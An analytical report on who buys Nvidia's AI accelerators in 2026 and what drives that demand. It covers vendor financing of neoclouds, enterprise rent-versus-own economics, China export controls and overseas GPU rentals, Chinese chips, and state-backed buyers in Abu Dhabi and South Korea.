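Critics argue that Nvidia is paying for some of its own sales. Suppose it invests $1 billion in a cloud company, which borrows another $3 billion and spends $3 billion of the $4 billion on GPUs. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia makes a gross profit of $2.25 billion on the sale, so it is still $1.25 billion ahead if its shares in the company become worthless. The sale makes demand look strong in Nvidia's accounts, but the customer might not have ordered the GPUs without Nvidia's investment.

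Cape Fear Advisors' *NVIDIA Q1 FY27* similarly argues that Nvidia has replaced independent demand from China with demand that it partly finances. Nvidia's equity portfolio doubled to $73.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, and $15.9 billion of the increase was unrealized gains. The other $21 billion or so was presumably mostly new investment, and would equal 28% of Nvidia's data center revenue that quarter. Some of that money won't come back as orders for years, if at all, and some recipients would have bought GPUs anyway.

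Nvidia also gives some customers longer to pay. The amount customers owed it rose 64% in the July quarter, to $63 billion, while revenue grew 18%, according to the venture investor Tunguz. Nvidia took an average of 60 days to collect payment, up from 45. Kress attributed this to longer payment terms for "certain investment-grade customers" on large agreements. That would exclude CoreWeave, whose bonds are rated junk, and suggests that even stronger buyers want more time to pay.

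Nvidia replies that the demand is real. Its co-founder, Jensen Huang, called neocloud demand "off the charts" in October (Dina, *Huang*, 2026). He has also described Nvidia's systems as the "easiest to finance", since the owner can rent a GPU to many other companies if the first customer leaves. In November, Kress added that the Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are underway (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). At least one other company must therefore be willing to take a risk on the project.

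The shortage of GPUs supports Nvidia's case for 2026. In August, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said its near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", Fortune (2026) reported. If Nvidia can sell every GPU it makes, helping one customer mostly changes who gets the GPUs and has little effect on total sales. The objection will be stronger if supply catches up with demand, because Nvidia could then use its money to create sales it would not otherwise make. Its guarantees would also be most likely to cost it money then, because tenants would be struggling and few other companies would want their buildings.

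### Financing after the autumn sell-off

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, and smaller companies had trouble first. Firmus, an AI cloud company, failed to complete its planned stock market listing, and by late October Nvidia was in talks to support the company, Dina reported. Nvidia might therefore take on some of the risk that stock market investors had declined.

CoreWeave could still borrow, but unsecured debt had become very expensive. It had raised more than $10 billion in the second quarter, partly through unsecured debt, according to The Energy Mag. In November its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that "at current yields" it didn't intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027. It planned an investment-grade loan tied to customer contracts, at an expected interest rate of 7% to 7.5%. That was about half the yield on its junk bonds, so borrowing $10 billion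 at the lower rate would save around $700 million a year.

CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers within three months, more than twice the $4.2 billion it had raised from convertible notes in the third quarter. It set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares, which would raise less money if its share price fell. Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that the November results halted a slide in the company's shares.

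So far, the sell-off has made CoreWeave's growth more dependent on its customers' credit. Microsoft or Meta can prepay billions of dollars and make a loan look safe, while a startup that wants a few hundred GPUs can do neither, even if it would pay more per hour. If unsecured debt stays expensive, neoclouds will have more reason to rent their new capacity to the largest customers.

### More owners than users

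These companies have increased the number of large GPU owners, but most of their known demand comes from the same few users. SpaceX rents to Anthropic and probably Google. OpenAI accounted for more than half of Oracle's backlog in late 2025. The largest known contracts at CoreWeave and Nebius are with Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Counting each owner as a separate source of demand therefore overstates how diverse Nvidia's business is.

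CoreWeave's revenue provides some evidence of broader demand. Customers outside its top two paid about $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, everyone except the largest customer had paid only about $450 million. But a customer could pay over $300 million a quarter and still fall below the 10% threshold for a separate entry in CoreWeave's filings, so the $1.7 billion may include several more hyperscalers and model developers.

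Nvidia benefits when these companies buy the accelerators, even if the users stay the same. CoreWeave and SpaceX don't have a mature accelerator of their own, and Oracle won't offer Google's TPUs until 2027. So when Microsoft rents from a neocloud, it usually gets Nvidia GPUs, whatever progress it makes with its own Maia chips. Renting also makes it easier for Microsoft to switch later, because it can move the work to its own chips when a contract ends. The neocloud then has to find another customer for GPUs that are several years old.

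## Enterprises: renting, buying servers or paying for model access

Enterprises are companies outside the technology and AI industries, such as banks, drug makers and manufacturers. They probably buy less than a tenth of what Nvidia sells to data centers, although nobody publishes the figure. Most use AI on hardware that another company owns, and that company often picks the chip, so custom accelerators can spread among enterprises that never chose them.

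### Three ways to get compute

An insurer that wants to summarize claims can send each one to a model such as Claude and pay per token. It may also pay a monthly fee for each employee who uses an assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot. Either way, the model's provider chooses the chip. Anthropic might answer one request on a TPU and the next on Trainium, and the insurer usually can't tell.

If the insurer wants to run its own software, or adapt an open model (one whose weights anyone can download), it can rent accelerators from a cloud company. It then has to choose the chip itself, because its software must work on that chip. It also pays for every hour it reserves, even if the chips are idle.

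The third option is to buy servers and put them in the insurer's own data center or in rented space. Some companies do this to keep sensitive data on site, and a few cut their servers off from outside networks. But owning servers limits the choice of models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models, so the insurer would mostly have to run open models. Google is an exception among the big developers, since it offers Gemini for customers' own data centers.

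Surveys are better at measuring whether companies use AI than where it runs. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses from a sample of about 1.2 million whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Around 18% said yes in early 2026, but this figure counts a shop whose owner uses a chatbot the same as a bank with its own GPUs. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 495 American decision makers in November 2025 and estimated that companies had spent $12.5 billion that year on access to models, about three times the $4 billion they spent on infrastructure for training their own.

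Spending on model access has since grown far beyond that. If businesses that pay by usage still provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, that company alone would collect over $50 billion a year from them at its third-quarter pace. Many of these businesses are software companies, so the enterprise share is smaller, but it could still exceed what enterprises spend on AI servers.

### Why the published totals are too high

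Nvidia's ACIE category combines enterprise purchases with those of neoclouds and government-backed projects. Describing demand beyond the hyperscalers in August, Colette Kress also pointed to nearly 20 young AI companies with annualized revenue above $1 billion, Estrada reported. The examples were Cursor, Figma and Together AI, which all sell software or computing services.

Dell's figures have a similar problem. Dell Technologies (2026) reported $60.2 billion of AI orders in the quarter that ended on October 30 and more than 7,500 customers for its AI systems, up from just over 4,000 customers in February, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Most of the 3,500 or so new customers must be ordinary businesses or public bodies, since there aren't thousands of neoclouds. But a few customers are enormous. Futurum Group's *Dell Technologies Q2 FY 2027* lists CoreWeave, Nscale and major AI providers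 alongside corporate clients, and IREN's order for its Microsoft contract was worth $5.8 billion.

Dell doesn't publish how its orders divide among enterprises, neoclouds and governments, but its product mix gives some indication. In *Q4 2026 Dell Technologies Inc Earnings Call*, from February, chief operating officer Jeff Clarke said the $43 billion backlog was "overwhelmingly" Grace Blackwell, Nvidia's system that combines its GPUs with its own processors. Enterprises were more interested in air-cooled Blackwell servers with conventional x86 processors. Demand for these was rising, but mainly in Dell's pipeline of possible future orders. Enterprises therefore probably accounted for little of the backlog, though it may leave out small enterprise orders that Dell shipped quickly.

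Clarke said in November that Dell verifies each customer's access to capital, land and power, according to *Dell and HP beat expectations, but their fortunes are diverging* (Wheatley, 2026). Because a bank that wants four servers for an existing data center doesn't need land, this check also suggests that the largest orders come from customers building new data centers.

Orders also far exceed installations. Dell's AI server revenue was $22.0 billion in the October quarter, barely a third of the value of its new orders. Its $132.3 billion backlog would take six quarters to deliver at that rate. Dell expects AI server revenue of about $78 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2027.

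Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), a smaller rival, probably depends more on ordinary businesses. Resellers and other partners handled 63% of its cloud and AI segment's $11.25 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in October, according to Burke (2026), in *HPE CEO Antonio Neri On ‘Amazing’ Channel Performance, Accelerating ‘Momentum’ In 2027*, and large AI companies have less need for a reseller. But the segment also includes storage and ordinary servers. Faisal (2026), in *HPE Posts Its Fastest Revenue Growth on Record*, puts server revenue at $8.8 billion, which appears to cover servers of every kind.

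Demand for ordinary servers is easy to mistake for demand for accelerators. In May, Clarke said large enterprises drove most of the demand for Dell's traditional servers, CIO Dive reported. Some of those servers do support AI. On its September earnings call, Dell Technologies (2026) said customers increasingly need CPUs for AI agents, which use ordinary software to search files or run programs. An enterprise could therefore buy many new servers because of AI and still rely on its model provider for accelerators.

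### An estimate of enterprise purchases

Some companies have disclosed individual installations. BNY, a New York bank, said in March 2024 that it was the first major bank to install one of Nvidia's H100 supercomputers, made up of dozens of eight-GPU servers. The drug maker Eli Lilly announced in October 2025 that it would own and run a system with just over 1,000 B300 GPUs to help discover drugs. At around $500,000 for an eight-GPU server, Lilly's system would cost about $64 million, or 1% of IREN's order from Dell.

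Manufacturers' plans can be much larger. In October 2025, Hyundai Motor Group announced a plan to use 50,000 Blackwell GPUs to develop self-driving cars, robots and factory software. At $50,000 each, the GPUs would cost $2.5 billion. Few enterprises could use that many, and South Korea's government is also involved in the project.

To estimate the total, suppose that 7,000 of Dell's customers are enterprises and that each buys two to five eight-GPU servers a year. At $500,000 per server, they would spend $7 billion to $17.5 billion, or 9% to 22% of Dell's expected AI server revenue. For HPE, suppose that AI systems make up a quarter to a half of its server revenue and that enterprises buy half of them. That adds $4 billion to $9 billion a year. Other server makers, such as Lenovo and Supermicro, might sell enterprises about as much as HPE does.

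| Seller | Assumed AI server sales to enterprises, per year |
|---|---|
| Dell | $7–17.5 billion |
| HPE | $4–9 billion |
| Others | $4–9 billion |
| Total | about $15–35 billion |

If Nvidia receives 70% of the price of each server, enterprises account for roughly $11 billion to $25 billion of its revenue. That would be 3% to 7% of its data center revenue, which was $334 billion in the four quarters to October 2026.

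The number of servers per customer is the weakest assumption. If Dell's enterprise customers bought ten servers each, they would spend $35 billion a year with Dell, and the enterprise share of Nvidia's sales could reach 11%. Dell's customer count is also a running total, so it may include companies that bought one server two years ago, which would make the true figure lower.

Nvidia's ACIE revenue, which was $140 billion over the same four quarters, at least puts a ceiling on enterprises' share. CoreWeave probably spent around $23 billion of that, if equipment makes up 60% of its capital expenditure. Sovereign projects would account for another $50 billion if they still make up 15% of Nvidia's sales, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, and if Nvidia counts them all in ACIE. That leaves $67 billion, or 20% of Nvidia's data center revenue, for enterprises, every other neocloud and many AI startups,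 so enterprises' share must be well below 20%.

### Renting or owning one server

Dell says owning can be cheaper "for the right workloads". Whether owning is cheaper depends mostly on how many hours a company uses the server. In the example below, a company buys one eight-GPU Blackwell server for $500,000, including networking equipment. It borrows the money at 8% and repays it over four years, after which the server is worth nothing. The other costs are plausible figures for a small installation.

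| Cost of owning | Per year |
|---|---|
| Loan payments | $151,000 |
| Space, power and cooling (14 kilowatts at $200 per kilowatt per month) | $34,000 |
| Hardware support, at 5% of the price | $25,000 |
| A quarter of a system administrator's time | $50,000 |
| Total | $260,000 |

The server provides 70,080 GPU-hours a year (8 GPUs × 8,760 hours). If the company uses all of them, each costs about $3.70. SemiAnalysis put the cost of a newer GB300 at $2.31 an hour for a large operator, which borrows more cheaply and spreads its staff over thousands of servers.

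A company that rents by the hour pays only for the hours it needs. If the rental price is $p$ per GPU-hour, owning becomes cheaper once utilization, the share of hours in which the company needs the server, exceeds

$$u = \frac{260{,}000}{70{,}080 \times p}$$

GPU rental prices vary widely. Microsoft pays IREN roughly $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, if IREN's four data centers for the contract hold around 100,000 GPUs or somewhat fewer. But Microsoft committed to five years and paid part of the money upfront. CoreWeave's list price for a B200 in 2025 was $8.60 an hour. An ordinary enterprise might pay around $6.

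| Rental price per GPU-hour | Utilization above which owning is cheaper |
|---|---|
| $3 | Never |
| $4 | 93% |
| $6 | 62% |
| $8.60 | 43% |

At $6, the server has to be busy for about 15 hours a day, including weekends, to justify buying it. If a company uses it for ten hours each working day, the server is in use only 30% of the time, and the company should rent. A bank that checks transactions for fraud around the clock should probably buy.

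The result also depends on how long the server stays useful. Spreading the loan over six years, the life CoreWeave assumes for its servers, lowers the break-even utilization at a $6 rent from 62% to 52%. A three-year life raises it to 72%. Buying also locks in today's price. If rents started at $6 and fell by 20% a year, they would average about $4.40 over four years, and the company would need 84% utilization to break even.

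Utilization doesn't matter if the company rents on a fixed contract, because it pays for idle hours too. It should compare the contract price with $3.70. A company with steady demand may well get a lower price than that, since the cloud company has lower costs per server.

Paying per token avoids the problem of idle hardware. A model provider combines the requests of thousands of customers, so its chips can be busy even if each customer needs them for only a few minutes a day. Paying per token is therefore the natural choice for most small users, unless their data has to stay on site or they need their own model.

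### How enterprise demand could favor custom accelerators

Much of the enterprise demand for AI is for steady inference. An insurer that has tested a model and built it into its claims system may run the same model on similar documents every night for a year. As long as the answers are good, the insurer has little reason to care which chip produces them, but it will care about the cost. If it spends $10 million a year on this work, a service that costs 30% less saves it $3 million a year.

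Trainium3's low cost in the AgentX benchmark makes it well suited to work such as reading claims overnight, where its longer wait for the first token makes no difference. That wait can annoy somebody talking to a customer service agent.

If the insurer uses a model through Bedrock, Amazon can move the work to Trainium and either lower the price or keep the savings. Demand shifts away from GPUs in both cases. Competition should eventually push providers to pass some of the savings on to customers, but Amazon has less reason to cut prices during a shortage.

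Cheaper rentals of custom chips would also weaken the case for owning GPUs. If the insurer could run its software on a custom chip that did the same work for $4.20 an hour instead of $6, it would need 88% utilization of its own GPU server to break even.

Enterprises that want hardware on their own premises may now be able to get it from Google. Ghoshal notes that Google's first deliveries of TPUs to customers' data centers came during a global shortage of high-end GPUs, which was raising costs and delaying companies' AI projects. A company that can't get enough GPUs may try a TPU even if it would normally prefer Nvidia.

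Trading firms look like the most promising enterprise customers. Alphabet's chief executive named capital markets firms as possible TPU buyers, and Clarke named high-frequency traders as a source of demand for Dell's air-cooled servers. These firms can afford good engineers and often write their own software. They also have reasons to keep their trading models in-house.

### What keeps enterprises on GPUs

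CUDA is a bigger obstacle to switching chips for many enterprises than for Anthropic or OpenAI, because enterprises often buy their software rather than write it. A drug maker may use a molecular simulation program that its supplier wrote for Nvidia's chips. The drug maker can't move the program to a TPU without the source code, and the supplier won't move it for one customer.

Even when a company has the code, the savings may be too small to justify switching. Suppose moving one application to a custom chip takes $300,000 of engineers' time and cuts its computing costs by 30%. If the application uses one server that costs $260,000 a year, the company saves $78,000 a year and needs almost four years to recover the money, by which time the server is due for replacement. If the application uses ten servers, the company recovers the money in under five months.

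A large bank may have enough servers in total and still struggle to benefit from custom chips, because it uses its servers for dozens of separate programs. Each program needs its own changes and tests, and in a regulated business may also need a new approval. Model developers, by contrast, run a handful of programs on enormous numbers of chips.

Staff are another constraint. Many developers use Nvidia's tools, so a manufacturer can hire an employee or consultant who already knows CUDA. Engineers who can tune a program for a TPU or Trainium are much rarer, and AI companies pay them very well. Amazon's TorchNeuron should reduce the need for such engineers, at least for ordinary PyTorch programs.

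Enterprises also want one company to call when something breaks. Dell's staff install the servers and repair them on site, and HPE has a large network of resellers that do similar work. Pat O'Dell, who runs one of them, told Burke that customers increasingly like having a single vendor and partner for all their hardware and the software that manages it. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, considers HPE one of only two viable options for enterprises that want to run Nvidia's systems on their own premises (Wheatley, 2026, *HPE's stock slides despite record revenue growth and upbeat forecast*). That probably underrates Lenovo and others. Still, an enterprise would find fewer than two such suppliers for Trainium today, and to get a TPU it would have to satisfy Google's terms.

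This supports the analyst Zeus Kerravala's view that Nvidia's advantage has always come more from the systems, software and supply chain it has built around its chips than from the chips themselves (*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026). Hyperscalers can build much of that themselves, so a cheaper chip is worth more to Amazon than to a manufacturer.

Small orders make it harder for Google and Amazon to sell their chips to enterprises. An enterprise can buy a single air-cooled GPU server that uses about 14 kilowatts and will run in many existing data centers. Google's TPU contracts, however, are for very large-scale work, and Amazon plans to start with complete systems. A hospital that needs eight accelerators isn't a worthwhile customer for either company yet. Resellers could eventually combine many small orders, as they do for HPE, but Google or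 Amazon would first have to offer a small system and train the resellers to support it.

### Adoption so far

Enterprises already use custom accelerators indirectly, through model services. There is much less evidence that they choose to rent or buy them.

| How enterprises get compute | Custom accelerators in use | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a model | Trainium runs most of Bedrock's inference; Maia 200 runs some OpenAI models for Azure | Maia 300, from 2027 |
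| Renting accelerators | TPUs on Google's cloud and Trainium on Amazon's | TPUs from Oracle and the Blackstone venture, from 2027 |
| Owning servers | TPU deliveries since the second quarter of 2026, with no enterprise buyer named | Trainium sales, from late 2027 |

Bedrock's rapid growth doesn't show how many enterprises would have picked Trainium themselves. Startups and software companies may account for most of that growth.

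Google doesn't say how many of its significant TPU customers are enterprises rather than AI companies. Cartesia and the Lieber Institute, two early users of TorchNeuron, show that organizations outside Amazon can use Trainium, but neither resembles a bank moving its existing software off GPUs.

There is even less evidence of enterprises owning custom chips. Ghoshal noted in July that the unnamed buyers of Google's first TPU systems could be large enterprises, governments or other cloud providers, but the buyers identified since then are model developers and cloud companies. Dell's AI customers, meanwhile, increased from more than 6,500 to more than 7,500 in one quarter. Enterprises that buy their own accelerators still overwhelmingly buy GPUs, and most will have no alternative until Google or Amazon offers a system as small as an eight-GPU server.

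## Chinese companies and state-backed buyers

Chinese companies need permission from Washington, and sometimes from Beijing, to buy Nvidia's GPUs. State-backed buyers elsewhere also depend on governments, for money, export licenses or both. Nvidia no longer includes China in its forecasts for data center chips. Chinese companies have turned to renting GPUs abroad and using chips from Chinese designers, but in November 2026 the United States made renting much harder.

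### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia's annual report gives its sales to customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year ended | Sales to Chinese customers | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

If Nvidia's sales to China had grown as fast as its other sales in the last of these years, they would have reached about $47 billion, $27 billion more than they did.

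These figures cover all products, including gaming cards. They probably also include sales of chips that never went to China, for example if Hong Kong-based Lenovo bought GPUs for a German client.

Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027 and assumes no data center compute revenue from China, secwatch.observer reports. Nvidia (2026) made the same assumption in August for the previous quarter. The forecast can still include revenue from GPUs that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

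### The rules in Washington and Beijing

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower versions for Chinese customers, starting with the A800 and H800. After the US government tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia followed with the H20. In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter.

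The US position has since softened. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, used to deny licenses by default for chips like Nvidia's H200. Since January 15, 2026, it has considered applications case by case, according to *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The exporter has to certify that the United States has enough supply, have a third party in the United States test the chips, and check who will use them, including remotely. A recent Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100.

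Beijing limits purchases of foreign AI chips because it wants Chinese chip designers to have customers and doesn't want to rely on a supplier that Washington can cut off. China has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*. Its pressure on private companies has been less formal. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in the H20, and the Financial Times reported that they had told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip.

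Either government can therefore stop a sale, so it is sensible for Nvidia to assume zero revenue from China, even though it could legally sell some chips there with a license.

### Renting GPUs abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent GPUs in Indonesia that it couldn't import. US rules controlled where the chips went and who received them, but mostly didn't restrict who used them over the internet.

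3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes a deal that gave a Chinese startup, INF Tech, the use of GPUs owned by an Indonesian telecom company, Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. The server maker Aivres found INF Tech, which wanted computing capacity, and Indosat then bought 32 GB200 racks from Aivres for about $100 million. The racks contain 2,304 GPUs, so Indosat paid about $43,000 each, an ordinary price. Nvidia's accounts would presumably show only a sale to Aivres.

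Bigger companies made similar arrangements. Tom's Hardware names ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba as the most visible examples. The British neocloud Nscale has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese companies, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One lease gives Tencent access to 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia. If the leases run for five years at $3 per GPU-hour, near the top of the range for Microsoft's contract with IREN, they would cover about 23,000 GPUs, compared with the 220,000 reportedly covered by Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX.

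Many Chinese developers train their models abroad and run them in China, according to data center industry sources who spoke to the magazine Caijing, 陆 reports. Training needs thousands of fast chips on one network, which is hard to assemble in China. Developers can then copy the finished model to a Chinese data center, where slower chips can share the inference. This demand helped cause a building boom in the Malaysian state of Johor, where contracted data center capacity grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts.

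Nvidia defended these rentals, saying that the export rules allow such clouds "by design" and that it vets all cloud partners before supplying them, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*.

A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, such as a Malaysian unit, has needed a license to buy GPUs since November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But in May 2025 BIS said it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls from the Biden administration, and some sellers may have concluded that the older requirement had lapsed too. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have acquired Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries without licenses. BIS (2026) said in guidance dated May 31, 2026, that the older requirement still applied.

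Chinese buyers also get chips through smuggling, which is much harder to measure. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with restricted chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. The deal would cover only 256 GPUs, at eight per server. Epoch AI doesn't explicitly model smuggled chips, so its figures for China are probably somewhat low.

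### What the November rule changes

Moonshot also prompted the US government to examine chip rentals more closely. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy chief, accused the company of training on GB300s in Thailand to get around the export controls. By August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia's chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia then required partners to have at least 51% non-Chinese business. Expecting tighter rules, Chinese companies tried to reserve overseas capacity, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026).

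The new rule took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a license to deliver advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

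Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit in H100s is

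$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 760$$

The limit is equivalent to about 300 GB200s, or four racks. INF Tech's racks in Indonesia are nearly eight times the limit, and Tencent's 6,000 GB300s are at least 20 times the limit. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a cluster among several Chinese tenants or several sites, because the rule adds up the tenants' computing power and treats closely linked data centers as one.

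The rule mainly controls the delivery of chips rather than their rental, but it also affects GPUs that are already installed. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a neocloud that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips to stay competitive.

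Some sellers have gone further than the rule requires and told neoclouds that they won't supply any GPUs if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A seller gains little from a tenant just below the threshold and could get into trouble if that tenant expanded. Nscale may therefore have to choose between its Chinese customers and its supply of GPUs.

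The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the tenants are. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore expand in Johor more easily than a Malaysian cloud company can, which should leave more of the region's GPUs with the hyperscalers. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the restrictions on Chinese tenants. This exemption could help ByteDance, but it wouldn't let the company train large language models.

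Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas capacity, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, may have to delay its next flagship model into 2027. The Business Times attributes part of that delay to American developers' efforts to stop distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

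Asian data centers are already approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The market price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 per hour at the end of October to $7.19 about a month later. This small drop is consistent with Chinese tenants leaving, though the wider sell-off in AI companies may have contributed to it. Other customers will probably rent most of the GPUs while capacity is scarce.

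### Chinese accelerators

Huawei sells the best-known Chinese accelerator, Ascend. Its customers include state-owned telecom operators, public data centers and private model developers, and Huawei also uses the chips in its own cloud. Epoch AI has found no evidence of significant sales outside China.

Other companies have followed a path closer to Google's, by designing chips for their own data centers and then supplying them to others:

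| Designer | Accelerator | Known users |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend | Huawei's cloud, telecom operators, DeepSeek |
| Alibaba, through its T-Head unit | PPU | Alibaba's cloud, China Unicom |
| Baidu, through its Kunlunxin unit | Kunlun | Baidu, China Mobile |
| Cambricon, an independent designer | Siyuan | ByteDance and other technology companies |

In April 2025, Baidu said it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 of its Kunlun chips. That September, Chinese state television showed plans for a China Unicom data center with about 23,000 domestic accelerators, of which Alibaba had supplied 16,384. Tencent and ByteDance also have chip projects.

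Manufacturing is the main constraint. US controls restrict TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for these companies, so they depend heavily on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. These limits affected an early order by ByteDance, which asked for more than 100,000 Ascend chips in 2024 but had received fewer than 30,000 by July, Reuters reported that year.

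Huawei is trying to build its own supply chain. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from 2025, reports that Huawei had bought over $9 billion of chipmaking tools, to equip its own factories and to learn how to copy the tools. SemiAnalysis thought those factories might produce more than SMIC by 2026, which would free some of SMIC's capacity for Cambricon and others. But Chinese companies can't turn more silicon into more accelerators without enough high-bandwidth memory. The United States has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024, and Chinese memory makers are still catching up with SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

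China still has far less AI computing capacity than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips do less work per watt.

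Domestic chips have made more progress in inference. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek did not say what share of the traffic Ascend handled, so Nvidia's GPUs may still handle most of it. DeepSeek also published its inference code for Ascend, which could matter more than the traffic because other companies can reuse the code to get their own models running well on the chips.

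Training has been slower to move to Chinese chips, which are only beginning to power training runs, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Moonshot's warning that losing its rented GPUs would double the time between models also suggests that it can't easily get enough domestic chips for training.

### State-backed buyers in Abu Dhabi and South Korea

State-backed projects outside China mostly buy American chips, but they are hard to find in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia earned only $4.3 billion in revenue from customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China in the year to January 2026. If sovereign projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data center sales, as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, those sales came to about $29 billion. In that case, most of the chips must have gone through American, Taiwanese or Chinese companies, many of them server makers.

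The best-known project in the Gulf is Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company part-owned by the state fund Mubadala, is building it, presumably with help from its state backers. In May 2025, the partners said that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it and that they planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. At about 2 kilowatts per GPU, that phase could hold up to 100,000 GB300s.

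In May 2025 Reuters reported a draft agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get 20% of them, and American companies with data centers in the country would get the rest. At just under $50,000 per GPU, the full allowance would cost up to $25 billion a year, of which G42 would spend about $5 billion. Most of the apparent Emirati demand would therefore come from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

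The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. G42's allowance would use about 70 megawatts, or roughly a third of the power planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE. G42 would need more licenses to fill the rest, unless American companies brought their own GPUs.

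South Korea's government has kept more control. In 2025 it budgeted 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion) for some 13,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is about $80,000 per GPU, so the budget probably covers more than the hardware. The government chose three Korean companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, to buy and run the GPUs. It can assign more than 10,000 of them to Korean companies, universities and research institutes, including teams that are building national language models. The three companies can use the rest for their own business.

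| | Stargate UAE | South Korea's 2025 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | G42, probably with state support | The government |
| Who operates | OpenAI and Oracle | Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao |
| Who may use the chips | OpenAI and, for part of the capacity, Emirati organizations | Korean companies, universities and institutes, plus the operators |
| Share for US companies | 80% of the country's imports, under the draft agreement | None |
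| Size | Up to 100,000 GPUs in the first phase | About 13,000 GPUs |

The US could ask more of the Emirates than of South Korea, a close ally, because Gulf countries need export licenses and South Korea generally doesn't. The November 2026 rule confirmed the Gulf requirement. US officials have also worried that chips in the Gulf could end up in China or serve Chinese customers, which is less likely with an American operator.

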